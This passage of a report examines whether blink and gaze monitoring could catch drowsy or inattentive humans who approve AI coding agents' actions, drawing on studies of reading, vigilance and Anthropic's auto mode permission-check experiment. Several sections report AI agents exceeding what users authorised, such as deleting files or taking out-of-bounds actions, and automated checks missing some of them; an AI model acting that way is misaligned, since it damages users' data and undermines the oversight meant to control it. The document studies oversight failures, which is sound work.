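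Steindorf and Rummel then ran a much larger experiment and analysed data from 107 people who read two chapters of a book by the neurologist Oliver Sacks for up to half an hour. After each of ten chosen sentences, the researchers asked the readers about their thoughts. The readers reported thoughts unrelated to the text 18 percent of the time. Another 32 percent of the time, they reported thinking about something the text had brought to mind, and the researchers left these cases out of the main comparison.

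Longer reading times, more fixations and longer first fixations on words predicted that a reader's mind had wandered during a sentence, but the number of blinks did not, even though readers took longer over a sentence when their minds wandered and so had more time to blink. However, the researchers counted blinks within single sentences of about 31 words, and a reader blinks only a few times in the seconds such a sentence takes. A count over several minutes might reveal a small difference that a count over one sentence misses.

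The experiment also tested whether readers could pay more attention if they had a reason to. Steindorf and Rummel told one group to expect a very difficult comprehension test and the other a fairly easy one. The first group did expect a harder test, but their minds wandered about as often as the second group's, and they scored no better. Telling reviewers that the next batch is difficult may not make them read more closely either.

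Whether blink rate is linked to mind wandering is still an open question, though the more recent *Elevated Blink Rates Predict Mind Wandering* supports a link. It treats blink rate as an indirect indicator of activity in the brain's dopamine system. But an eyelid monitor designed to detect sleepiness usually measures how long the eyes are closed, not how often the person blinks.

*Blink durations reflect mind wandering during reading* compared texts on similar topics and found that people blinked for longer when reading the less engaging ones. *Extracting blinks from continuous eye-tracking data in a mind wandering paradigm* reports the same pattern in three experiments with different kinds of material. Both papers suggest mind wandering could explain the longer blinks.

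The comparison between dull and engaging material does not establish that explanation, because dull material can also make people sleepy, and sleepiness lengthens blinks. To separate mind wandering from sleepiness, researchers would need to compare blinks before reports of mind wandering with blinks before reports of attention, in people who are equally sleepy and reading the same text. Until they do, an employer who sees a reviewer's blinks lengthen during a tedious log file cannot tell whether the reviewer is drowsy or daydreaming.

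The same recording also contains blinks unrelated to attention. *Extracting blinks from continuous eye-tracking data in a mind wandering paradigm* warns that researchers process eye-tracking data inconsistently, and that some of their methods risk mistaking noise for blinks. This could be one reason the findings on mind wandering disagree.

### Looking without noticing

An employer might try to fill these gaps by recording where a reviewer looks. The recording can show that the reviewer never looked at the relevant line, but it cannot prove that a reviewer who did look at the line took it in.

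In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) showed that experts can look directly at something and fail to report it. They asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, yet 20 of the radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. The task was familiar to them and they were searching closely, but for nodules.

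Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on another task. It is a particular risk for people who review an AI system's work with a checklist. A programmer checking whether the code passes its tests may fail to notice a line that sends customer data to the wrong server, even while looking straight at it.

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman (2023) give several other reasons why a pilot's gaze and attention can differ. A pilot may look at an instrument while listening to a complicated radio message. Pilots also notice some changes at the edge of their vision without looking directly at them. Mumaw and Billman also cite research in which pilots' minds wandered during flight, although the pilots seemed able to prevent this when they expected a short, important period of monitoring.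 Supervisors might do the same before a request they know is risky, but that would not help with a dangerous request that looks routine.

Mumaw and Billman set sleepiness aside and assume an alert pilot, so these problems would remain even if an eyelid monitor worked perfectly.

### Looking at a warning and not reporting it

*Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) measured how often people look at a warning and still fail to report it. The participants were 26 postgraduate students rather than professional air traffic controllers. After training, they watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic and counted aircraft as they entered, took off and landed. During that time, 189 warnings appeared for ten seconds each, and the students had to note the type of each one.

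An eye tracker separated three kinds of failure:

| What happened | Number of warnings |
|---|---|
| The student never looked at the warning | 328 |
| The student looked but did not record it | 109 |
| The student looked but recorded the wrong kind | 95 |

Together these make up about 11 percent of the warnings shown. The student had looked at the warning in nearly four out of ten failures, so a gaze record alone would have suggested that they had seen it.

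Students fixated on the warnings they failed to record about as often as on the ones they recorded correctly, and looked at them for about as long in total. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers analysed eye movements for the full ten seconds when a student missed a warning, but only until the student recorded it when the response was correct. The students therefore had more time to look at the warnings they missed. Even so, the result means that an employer could not treat a minimum viewing time as proof of attention.

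Students' eyes did make larger jumps when the students recorded a warning than when they looked at it and did nothing. But recording a warning meant using another part of the screen, so the larger jumps may have been part of the response rather than a sign of noticing.

Blink frequency did not differ significantly between correct responses and the three kinds of failure. Li and colleagues did not report blink duration or PERCLOS. They kept the session to 50 minutes to limit mental fatigue, so the experiment mostly concerns people who were not yet tired. Within those limits, the results give no reason to expect blink counts to reveal a missed warning.

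People more often looked at a warning without recording it when one warning came right after another. A reviewer facing a rapid series of alerts may likewise look at each one without taking them all in, even with their eyes wide open.

### Checking the evidence and still accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias can also occur when people check the right information. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of an automated fault-diagnosis aid. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it even though they had called up the readings that contradicted it. They may not have taken in what the readings meant, or may have given them less weight than the automated advice.

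Mumaw and Billman describe a similar failure in a simulator study of airline pilots by Sarter and colleagues. During cruise, the researchers put a Boeing 747-400's autopilot in a mode that would prevent the aircraft from starting its planned descent. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was on before the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display showing the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

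The pilots may have overlooked the mode shown on the display, or they may have read it correctly without understanding how it would affect the aircraft. A clearer display might help a pilot who overlooked the mode, but one who misunderstood it needs training. So does a programmer who reads a command carefully but doesn't know that it also deletes the backups.

Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining gaze with other evidence. They suggest that the best evidence of awareness may be whether the pilot takes the right action when something changes. Evaluators can also listen to what pilots say as they work, briefly hide the display and ask for a current value, or test whether pilots know what each mode does. Each of these checks has a counterpart in review work. For example, an employer could hide a proposed change and ask the reviewer which files it would delete. A reviewer who had been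 reading mindlessly would probably struggle to answer, even if their blinking had looked normal.

Such questions also interrupt the work, and people may start to read for the question they expect instead of looking for faults. Asking afterwards avoids the interruption, but by then a reviewer may have forgotten something they did notice. Gaze may be worth recording as an added signal if it works well enough during long hours of reading.

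### What eyelid measures show in each case

The table lists what eyelid measures can show about each kind of inattention. The person in each case is not sleepy unless the description includes sleepiness.

| Kind of inattention | What the eyes usually do | What eyelid measures show |
|---|---|---|
| Long microsleep | Close for a second or more | A closure rule can detect it, unless the camera loses sight of the eyes |
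| Short lapse in a sleepy person | Often stay open | Often nothing at that moment, though PERCLOS over the surrounding minutes may be high |
| Turning away from the task | Move out of the camera's view | Missing data, which can have many causes |
| Vigilance decrement in a rested person | Mostly stay open | Blinks may become longer or more frequent during the watch, but this does not identify which signals the person missed |
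| Mind wandering while reading | Keep moving along the lines | Blink rate rises in some studies but not others; longer blinks with dull material could also reflect sleepiness |
| Looking at a warning without noticing it | Rest on the warning | No established sign; Li and colleagues found no difference in blink frequency |
| Automation bias | Stay open, sometimes on the evidence that contradicts the advice | No established sign |
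| Approval fatigue | Stay open | No established sign |

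## How much could drowsiness detection improve the approval of AI actions?

A drowsiness detector can only prevent mistakes that drowsiness causes. To estimate their number, an employer would need to know how often reviewers stop dangerous actions when they are fresh and how often they do so later on. The largest study with figures of this kind comes from Anthropic and covers permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code.

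### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

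The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, an automated check that replaces most permission prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from those figures.

| Number of commands | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

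Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an earlier figure of 93 percent. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval. Someone who read every prompt and refused 3 percent of them would have the same approval rate as someone who refused 3 percent without reading any.

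Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39 percent of those Claude Code proposes before starting a piece of work. Drowsiness doesn't explain this gap well, since a drowsy user should approve bad plans too. Plans tend to come at the start of a job, when the user may be more alert, and people can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. Even so, the gap suggests that many users read closely when a decision seems worth the effort.

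### Why did the testers catch fewer commands later on?

Anthropic reports no eye recordings or sleepiness ratings, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent could have several causes. One is that a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may stop reading while wide awake.

The fall may also be partly due to differences in who was still answering prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Any testers who clicked through prompts faster would have reached 50 prompts sooner and could make up more of the late group. To show that individuals get worse, researchers would have to give each person several dangerous commands at different points in a session, or randomly assign the position of a single command and check that everyone reached it.

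The setting was also artificial. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer might read more carefully when a command could wipe a real database. But people who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual.

Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default, so its comparison is worth checking closely. Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in their work and habits, and because an AI model graded the harm.

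People's checking can improve over a session. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their earlier solutions had done, and one participant said that learning of a failure had led them to suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped. The improvement would be surprising if fatigue were the main influence on their checking.

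### The most that a perfect detector could add

Drowsiness detection would raise the late catch rate in Anthropic's experiment from 5 to about 17 percent if sleepiness caused the whole fall, the detector identified every sleepy tester without a false alarm, and a break made each of them as careful as a fresh tester. Even then, about 83 percent of the dangerous commands would get through.

The gain over the whole experiment would be smaller, because many testers saw their dangerous command early. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, still far fewer than the 937 that auto mode blocked.

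Almost every assumption here favours the detector. In the sleep-loss experiment by Wilkinson and colleagues, the average duration of eye closures identified 71 percent of the minutes with three or more lapses. If a detector found 71 percent of sleepy testers and nothing else changed, the late catch rate would rise to about 13.5 percent.

One assumption works the other way. The calculation treats the early testers as fully alert, but some may have arrived tired, in which case the catch rate of alert people is above 17 percent. The experiment also did not test people at the end of a night shift, who may lose more of their ability to spot a bad command. A more general formula allows for both possibilities:

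Greatest possible gain = share of decisions made while drowsy × (catch rate when alert − catch rate when drowsy)

If alert reviewers catch only 17 percent of dangerous commands, drowsiness detection can add at most 17 percentage points, even if the reviewers are drowsy all night and catch nothing in that state. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team catches 60 percent when alert and 20 percent when drowsy, and is drowsy for a quarter of its decisions. A perfect detector could add 10 points. Drowsiness detection has more to offer where reviewers already do the job well when alert. If an employer's reviewers miss most dangerous commands even when alert, that is the larger problem to fix first.

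### How people approve actions in other studies

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much higher catch rate. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action individually blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the task.

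Several differences could explain why the participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had reason to stay suspicious. The prompts described each action in plain language instead of showing a command, and the study took only about 11 minutes on average. Approval also depended on what participants considered acceptable, with 88 percent approving an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21 percent approving a public post about the trip. The two experiments are too different to isolate the effect of any single feature, but their results are 46 percentage points apart, almost four times the drop from sleepiness in the upper-bound calculation.

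Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A developer may study every line of an agent's code and still let the agent run a command that deletes data, because the command leaves no trace in the finished code.

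Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more casually, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own habits. If those accounts are roughly right, much casual approval is habitual and would continue even if people were well rested.

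In other cases, nobody reads the prompt at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that how users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear how the action would affect files. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. An eyelid camera would not have helped where the user had turned the prompts off, and even a fully alert person could have misjudged the setup script. However, such reports would rarely mention sleepiness, so they cannot rule it out as a contributing cause.

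*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust it more. A drowsiness detector could at best identify the fatigue caused by sleepiness.

Simpler records may be better measures of the quality of a review. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed its silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Gaze, heart and breathing measurements did not reliably distinguish the two cases, and neither did people's own confidence. Time is an imperfect measure because fixing a defect itself takes time. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, which also needs no camera.

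### Missing an event and delaying an answer

In live monitoring, closed eyes can directly cause a person to miss an event. Suppose a control-room operator's eyes close 30 times an hour for three seconds each, a rate within the range researchers have found in rested people doing monotonous tasks. The operator's eyes are then shut for 90 seconds an hour, or 2.5 percent of the time.

The operator completely misses a one-second event only if it starts during the first two seconds of a closure. If it starts later, the eyes reopen before it ends. With 30 closures an hour, there are 60 such seconds in 3,600, so the probability is about 1.7 percent. For events shorter than the closures, the general formula is:

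Probability of missing the whole event = closures per hour × (closure length − event length) ÷ 3,600, with both lengths in seconds

The formula assumes that events occur at random and that all closures last the same time. Longer closures are disproportionately dangerous. A 15-second closure leaves 14 seconds in which a one-second event could start and finish unseen, the same total as seven three-second closures. The operator would see at least part of any event that lasted longer than the closure, but perhaps too late to act.

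Whether 1.7 percent is a serious risk depends on the event. It may be far too high for an operator who has to stop a vehicle before it enters a closed road. The figure also covers only events hidden by closed eyelids, but sleepy people miss many signals with their eyes open.

Closed eyes only delay the answer to a permission prompt. With the same 30 closures an hour, a prompt has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing while the reviewer's eyes are shut, and the reviewer then takes another 1.5 seconds on average to open them. Averaged over all prompts, the delay is about 0.04 seconds. Closures matter more if the software automatically approves an action when nobody responds within a few seconds, because a closure can then use up the time available for reading.

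In self-paced review, an eye closure itself does almost no harm. It matters because it suggests that the reviewer was sleepy before it began and will probably remain so after it ends. If a reviewer nods off for three seconds at 4:10, the approvals at 4:09 and 4:12 are both suspect, even though the reviewer's eyes were open for each. This fits the 42-hour experiment by Dinges and colleagues, in which PERCLOS tracked lapses better over 20 minutes than over one. But no published study appears to have measured how much worse sleepy reviewers are at finding a fault in a command, and without that figure an employer cannot calculate how much a warning would help.

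Many people who use coding agents combine both kinds of work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users grant it more freedom. Someone who works this way is closer to the control-room operator. An agent can delete a folder while that person's eyes are closed for three seconds, and they can read about it in the log only afterwards.

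### Decisions that remain after an automated check

Automated checks are taking over much of the approval work. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later release that extended it to every plan. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most Claude apps.

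In the version Anthropic first described, the agent could read files and edit those inside the project without any check. Most other actions went to a separate AI model, which received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation could not sway the decision. A fast first pass flagged suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasoned about them. The process blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

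When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

The check can greatly reduce the number of decisions a person has to make. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates above, the check would block about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. A person who reviewed every blocked action would make about 48 decisions instead of 10,000, and about one in six would involve a dangerous action, compared with one in a thousand without the check. The number of decisions would be even lower in practice, because the agent often finds another route without asking.

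This weakens the case for monitoring reviewers' eyelids in one respect, because the person no longer answers hundreds of prompts and drowsiness can affect fewer decisions. Even an alert person can't stop the dangerous actions that the check allows, unless they happen to be watching the agent. The software developer Simon Willison noted that 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would have passed the check.

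When an agent asks for fewer decisions, the case for drowsiness detection also becomes stronger in one respect, because each decision matters more and may come after an hour in which the supervisor had nothing to do. People who supervised a self-driving simulator became sleepier than people who drove it, and waiting for an agent to ask for help could have a similar effect. An employer would then have more reason to check alertness when the agent asks for a decision than to average eye closure over the whole shift.

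People do not necessarily read approval prompts more closely when they get fewer of them. Yan gave 44 participants an automated check that handled eight routine actions and left the other ten for them to decide, including all seven that went beyond the task. They approved 46 percent of those seven, compared with 40 percent among people who had to decide on all 18 actions. Sleepiness is unlikely to explain these approvals, because the sessions were so short.

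People also have to tell the check what they want. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated checks in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The checks approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. Unlike the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, most of the actions in this study were wrong only because they crossed limits that nobody had stated. For example, an agent might delete a colleague's old files when the user had meant only their own.

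When the researchers added those limits to the request, the checks approved only 8 to 26 percent of the affected actions, down from 67 to 92 percent. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs. The researchers took the limits from the test's answer key, so an ordinary user would probably state them less completely. Still, one clear sentence at the start of a task may prevent more bad actions than close attention to each prompt afterwards, and a reviewer can write it before a night shift, while still alert.

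Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Drowsiness detection may help most in these reviews, because a specialist who understands the system and expects trouble catches many harmful changes when alert and could miss many of them when drowsy. If that specialist would stop 80 percent of harmful changes when alert but only 40 percent when drowsy, the drop of 40 percentage points would be more than three times the 12-point fall among Anthropic's testers. The 80 and 40 percent rates are guesses, and an employer would have to measure the real ones with its own reviewers, by day and at the end of a night shift, before deciding whether to install a camera.

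## How would the measures have to change for long hours of reading and approving?

Reading at a screen changes how people blink even when they are wide awake. An eyelid monitor designed for drivers could flag an ordinary change of task as drowsiness. It could also miss a drowsy reviewer whose blinks are short because of the reading.

### How screen reading changes blinks

In *Blinking kinematics characterization during digital displays use*, Talens-Estarelles, Esteve-Taboada and colleagues (2021) filmed the blinks of 32 healthy people aged 20 to 26. In one session the participants looked at a cross three metres away. In the others, each a week apart, they read stories on a laptop, a tablet, an e-reader or a phone. The researchers filmed the last two and a half minutes of each 15-minute session.

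| Average | Distant cross | Laptop | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinks per minute | 20.4 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| Incomplete blinks | 38% | 56% | 10% |
| Distance the eyelid moved | 5.4 mm | 4.3 mm | 3.1 mm |
| Closed phase of a blink | 73 ms | 45 ms | 71 ms |
| Whole blink | 300 ms | 242 ms | 279 ms |

In an incomplete blink, the upper eyelid turns back before it reaches the lower one.

Blinks were 58 ms shorter on the laptop than with the cross. Drowsiness lengthens them by about as much, going by the 56 ms difference that Culemann and colleagues cite. If software measured a reviewer's alert baseline while they looked across the room, it could later score them as alert when they were reading drowsily at a laptop. With a baseline taken during reading, it could score an alert reviewer as drowsy when they stopped to think or take a phone call.

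PERCLOS has the same problem if blinks count towards it. Multiplying the number of blinks by the length of the closed phase gives roughly 1.5 seconds of closure per minute with the cross and 0.4 seconds on the laptop, or 2.5 and 0.7 percent of the time. This 1.8-point gap is close to the 2.3-point rise that Cai and colleagues found in younger drivers after 29 hours awake.

An employer could not correct for the screen simply by adding 58 ms to every measurement. The participants were young, rested their heads on a support, read for only 15 minutes and all did the sessions in the same order. Other studies have found effects of very different sizes. *Optical and motor changes associated with lighting and near vision tasks* cites one in which the blink rate fell from 18.4 to 3.6 per minute at a computer, and another in which people blinked 22 times a minute when relaxed, 10 times with a book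 and 7 times at a screen.

Readers also time their blinks to breaks in the text. Researchers at Ghent had 15 people read a novel and recorded 30,367 blinks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Your brain takes mini breaks each time you blink* (2025). The Star's *When blinking serves to give your brain a micro-break* (2025) reports that blinks were 4.9 times more likely at punctuation marks than elsewhere, 3.9 times more likely at the ends of lines and 6.1 times more likely where the two coincided. Code and log files have far more punctuation and line breaks than a novel, so the pattern may differ there.

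People also time their blinks around decisions. In *Eye-blinks in choice response tasks uncover hidden aspects of information processing*, Wascher, Heppner and colleagues (2015) ran three experiments in which people chose a response to what they saw. Participants held back their blinks while they expected new information and while they were deciding, then blinked shortly after pressing the button. The pattern was much the same when the right decision was not to press, so the finger movement was not the cause.

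A reviewer would probably blink little while reading a command and then blink just after clicking "approve". At the laptop rate of 9.8 blinks per minute, software that examined only the ten seconds before each click would have fewer than two blinks to measure. If it examined the ten seconds after the click instead, it would record a burst of blinks unrelated to sleepiness.

### Dry eyes and lowered eyelids

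Blinking spreads tears over the eye, so people who blink less often and less completely can get dry eyes. *Loss of Blink Regularity and Its Impact on Ocular Surface Exposure* notes that a large percentage of computer users report dryness during and after prolonged work. It gives the example of someone who blinks every 12 seconds but whose tear film breaks up after 10, which leaves part of the eye's surface exposed before each blink. A reviewer whose eyes sting six hours into a shift may squint or rest them more often, which would cause more false alarms. Talens-Estarelles and colleagues excluded people with dry eye disease, so their figures do not show how large this effect is.

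Looking down also causes false alarms, because the upper eyelid follows the gaze. In the experiment, the phone was 45 degrees below eye level and the laptop 10 degrees. When people looked at the phone, their eyelids moved only 57 percent as far in a blink as when they looked at the cross, which suggests that their eyes were little more than half as open before the blink. The cheap camera system that Quiles-Cucarella and colleagues built counts an eye as closed when it is less than three-quarters as open as usual. By that rule, a reviewer who approved requests on a phone could appear to be asleep the whole time. The usual PERCLOS threshold of 80 percent closure is much less likely to mistake a lowered gaze for a closed eye, but a camera above the main screen may not record the eyes well enough to apply it.

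The eyelids also closed more slowly with the phone than with the cross (76 versus 139 mm per second) because they had a shorter distance to travel. A rule based on speed alone would misclassify this as drowsiness. The amplitude-velocity ratio largely avoids this mistake because distance and speed fall together.

### When the camera loses the eyes

*Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (Dunn, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested two eye monitors on nine passenger-train engineers in a full-size simulator. The engineers drove a long, uneventful night run designed to make them tired and inattentive. All nine drove in front of a single fixed camera, and five also wore eye-tracking glasses.

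For the four engineers without the glasses, the camera typically tracked the eyelids with high quality for more than 95 percent of a session, but the lost time was unevenly spread. The engineers leaned back, stood up and moved around the cab, and the longest stretch of poor tracking lasted more than four minutes. Dunn and colleagues point out that people tend to move about more as fatigue sets in, to keep themselves awake. The camera would then lose their eyes when the recording was most needed.

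The eye-tracking glasses' software recorded one eye closure of 199 seconds, but the video showed that the software had lost track of the eyelid, probably because the glasses had shifted. The glasses also made the fixed camera less accurate, either by hiding the edges of the eyelids or by adding too much infrared light. Ordinary spectacles emit no infrared light, so they may interfere less with the camera.

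An office worker moves around less than a train engineer but may often turn to a second monitor or look down to type. *Blinks are strategically coupled with head movements in unconstrained natural gaze behavior* reports that people tend to blink as they move their heads. A reviewer who compares two screens may therefore blink often while turning, when a desk camera has its worst view of the eyes.

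The table sets out which error each of these conditions is likely to cause.

| Condition | Effect on the recording | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a baseline from another activity | Blinks are fewer and shorter | Missed drowsiness |
| Talking or resting, with a baseline from reading | Blinks are more frequent and longer | False alarm |
| Incomplete blinks | Fewer closures reach the 80 percent threshold | Missed drowsiness, if blinks count |
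| Dry eyes | The person squints or rests their eyes | False alarm |
| Looking down at a phone or keyboard | The eyes appear partly closed | False alarm, especially with a loose threshold |
| Turning to a second monitor, or reflections in glasses | No usable image of the eyes | Either, depending on how the software treats the gap |

### Baselines and phases of work

An employer would start by recording each reviewer when they are known to be alert. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* notes that blink rates differ substantially between people, and that one person's rate can change considerably within a few minutes. One short recording is therefore not enough, but several from rested days, made at the reviewer's own desk with their usual glasses, would give a steadier baseline. The employer would have to repeat them after changing the monitor or camera.

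According to a University of Essex account of a 2026 focus group on eye tracking at work, a few specialists worried that systems without a "learning loop" would misclassify people whose eyes differ from the average. The evidence on age and blinking supports this concern. But if the loop learned from every shift and a reviewer slept badly for a month, the software would gradually come to treat their drooping eyelids as normal. It would be safer to update the baseline only from sessions in which other evidence, such as a good night's sleep and a low KSS rating, suggests that the reviewer was alert.

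Next, the software should compare blinks made during the same kind of activity. It can usually detect from activity on the screen whether the reviewer is reading a proposed change, writing a comment or waiting for the agent to finish. Blinks made while reading should be compared with a reading baseline, and blinks in the second or two after a click are best left out or compared with those after earlier clicks. The type of text matters too, because blinks last longer when the material is dull, as *Blink durations reflect mind wandering during reading* found, so an hour of reading log files is a poor baseline for an hour of reading unfamiliar code.

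### Windows and separate rules

A reviewer who blinks ten times a minute gives the software few blinks to average. If the length of one person's blinks has a standard deviation of 80 ms, the average over one minute would have a typical error of about 25 ms, nearly half the difference the software is meant to detect. Over 20 minutes of reading, or about 200 blinks, the error would fall to about 6 ms. In practice it would fall less, because neighbouring blinks tend to be alike.

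Twenty minutes is also about the window that Dinges and colleagues thought a PERCLOS monitor might need. But a single microsleep barely changes an average over that long. A 1.5-second closure adds only about 0.1 percentage points to PERCLOS over 20 minutes, compared with 2.5 over one minute. A monitor therefore needs one rule for slow drift, which compares the last 20 minutes with the person's baseline, and another that records any closure longer than about a second as soon as it happens. The second rule alone would miss slow drift, because a reviewer's blinks may lengthen by 60 ms over a night without any of them lasting a second.

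The best evidence of slow drift in review work comes from breast screening. Chen, Sudin and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, recorded the eyes of trained staff reading three-dimensional X-ray scans of the breast at their usual workstations. Each reader judged 40 scans with diagnoses known to the researchers, which took almost two hours on average. Among the 23 readers with usable data, the average blink lasted 49 ms on the first scan and lengthened by 0.38 ms with each scan, or about 15 ms over the session. These blinks are much shorter than in other studies because the researchers timed only the part of each blink when the eye was open 4 mm or less.

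A rise of 15 ms is less than the gap between two frames of the researchers' 60-frames-per-second camera. They could detect it only by averaging over many blinks and readers, and a monitor could not easily detect it in one person on one morning. Blink duration rose because there were fewer blinks of up to 50 ms and more of 51 to 100 ms. Closures longer than half a second did not become significantly more common, so a rule based on long closures would not have detected a trend.

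The readers' accuracy did not change significantly over the session either, but the reported confidence interval doesn't rule out a real decline. A reader who began at 80 percent accuracy could have fallen to about 70 percent by the last scan. The readers also had a break about every 40 minutes while the researchers copied data, which may have kept them fresh. Chen and colleagues interpret the longer blinks as visual fatigue, but they did not measure tiredness separately, and drying eyes might have had the same effect. The experiment does show that blinks can lengthen during review work without a detectable loss of accuracy, so an employer should not treat longer blinks as proof of worse reviewing.

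### A "no valid data" state

When the camera cannot record the eyes, the software should report that it has no valid data, because counting the missing time as either open or closed eyes distorts the score. Suppose the camera records a reviewer's eyes for 40 seconds of a minute, during which they are closed for four seconds, and loses them for the other 20. PERCLOS over the recorded time is 10 percent. Counting the missing time as open eyes would lower it to 6.7 percent, and counting it as closed eyes would raise it to 40 percent.

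Leaving out the gap is the best of these choices when gaps are short and unrelated to alertness. But a tired reviewer who keeps turning away from the screen may leave gaps that are long and related to alertness. The software should therefore also report how much of each window it recorded and withhold the score when that amount is too small. The employer would need trials at real desks to set the minimum.

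Missing data can also be a warning. Dunn and colleagues note that when the camera loses someone's face for minutes, the person may have left the cab or collapsed, and the system they tested could not distinguish either from a tracking fault. In an office, the software could at least check whether approvals were still arriving. Any approvals made after a reviewer's face has been out of view for four minutes are worth checking, although poor lighting may have caused the gap.

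Missing data also limits how many people a monitor can cover. Chen and colleagues had to discard the recordings of three of their 26 readers. Of the rest, one lost data for 30 percent of scans and another for 45 percent. These losses occurred with a three-camera system that researchers adjusted for each person before the session.

### Gaze and reading time

Other signals could help identify reviewers who are awake but not reading properly. If someone approves a change to five files and a gaze recording shows that they looked at only two, the employer knows they did not check the other three. A record of which files the reviewer opened gives some of the same information without a camera.

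It is much harder to tell from gaze whether someone is taking in what they read. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) describes programs trained to recognise mind wandering from eye movements, which were right 59 to 74 percent of the time. It also reports that readers' minds wander during roughly 20 to 40 percent of reading, so a program that labelled every moment "attentive" would be right 60 to 80 percent of the time. The trained programs did better than chance in their developers' tests, but an employer should expect many wrong answers about individual moments.

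The most useful signs were measures over a whole passage, such as the average length of fixations, rather than how long the reader looked at particular words. This is encouraging for use at work, because the software does not have to identify exactly which word someone is reading, so a cheap camera's errors should affect these measures less.

### Pupil responses

Pupils widen briefly when people react to something that matters to their task. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022) had 28 students watch four rotating patterns for half an hour and press a key whenever one fell out of step. Another 25 people took a version of the PVT. In both tasks, performance declined over time and pupils widened less in response to events. Pupil size before each event had no consistent relationship with performance.

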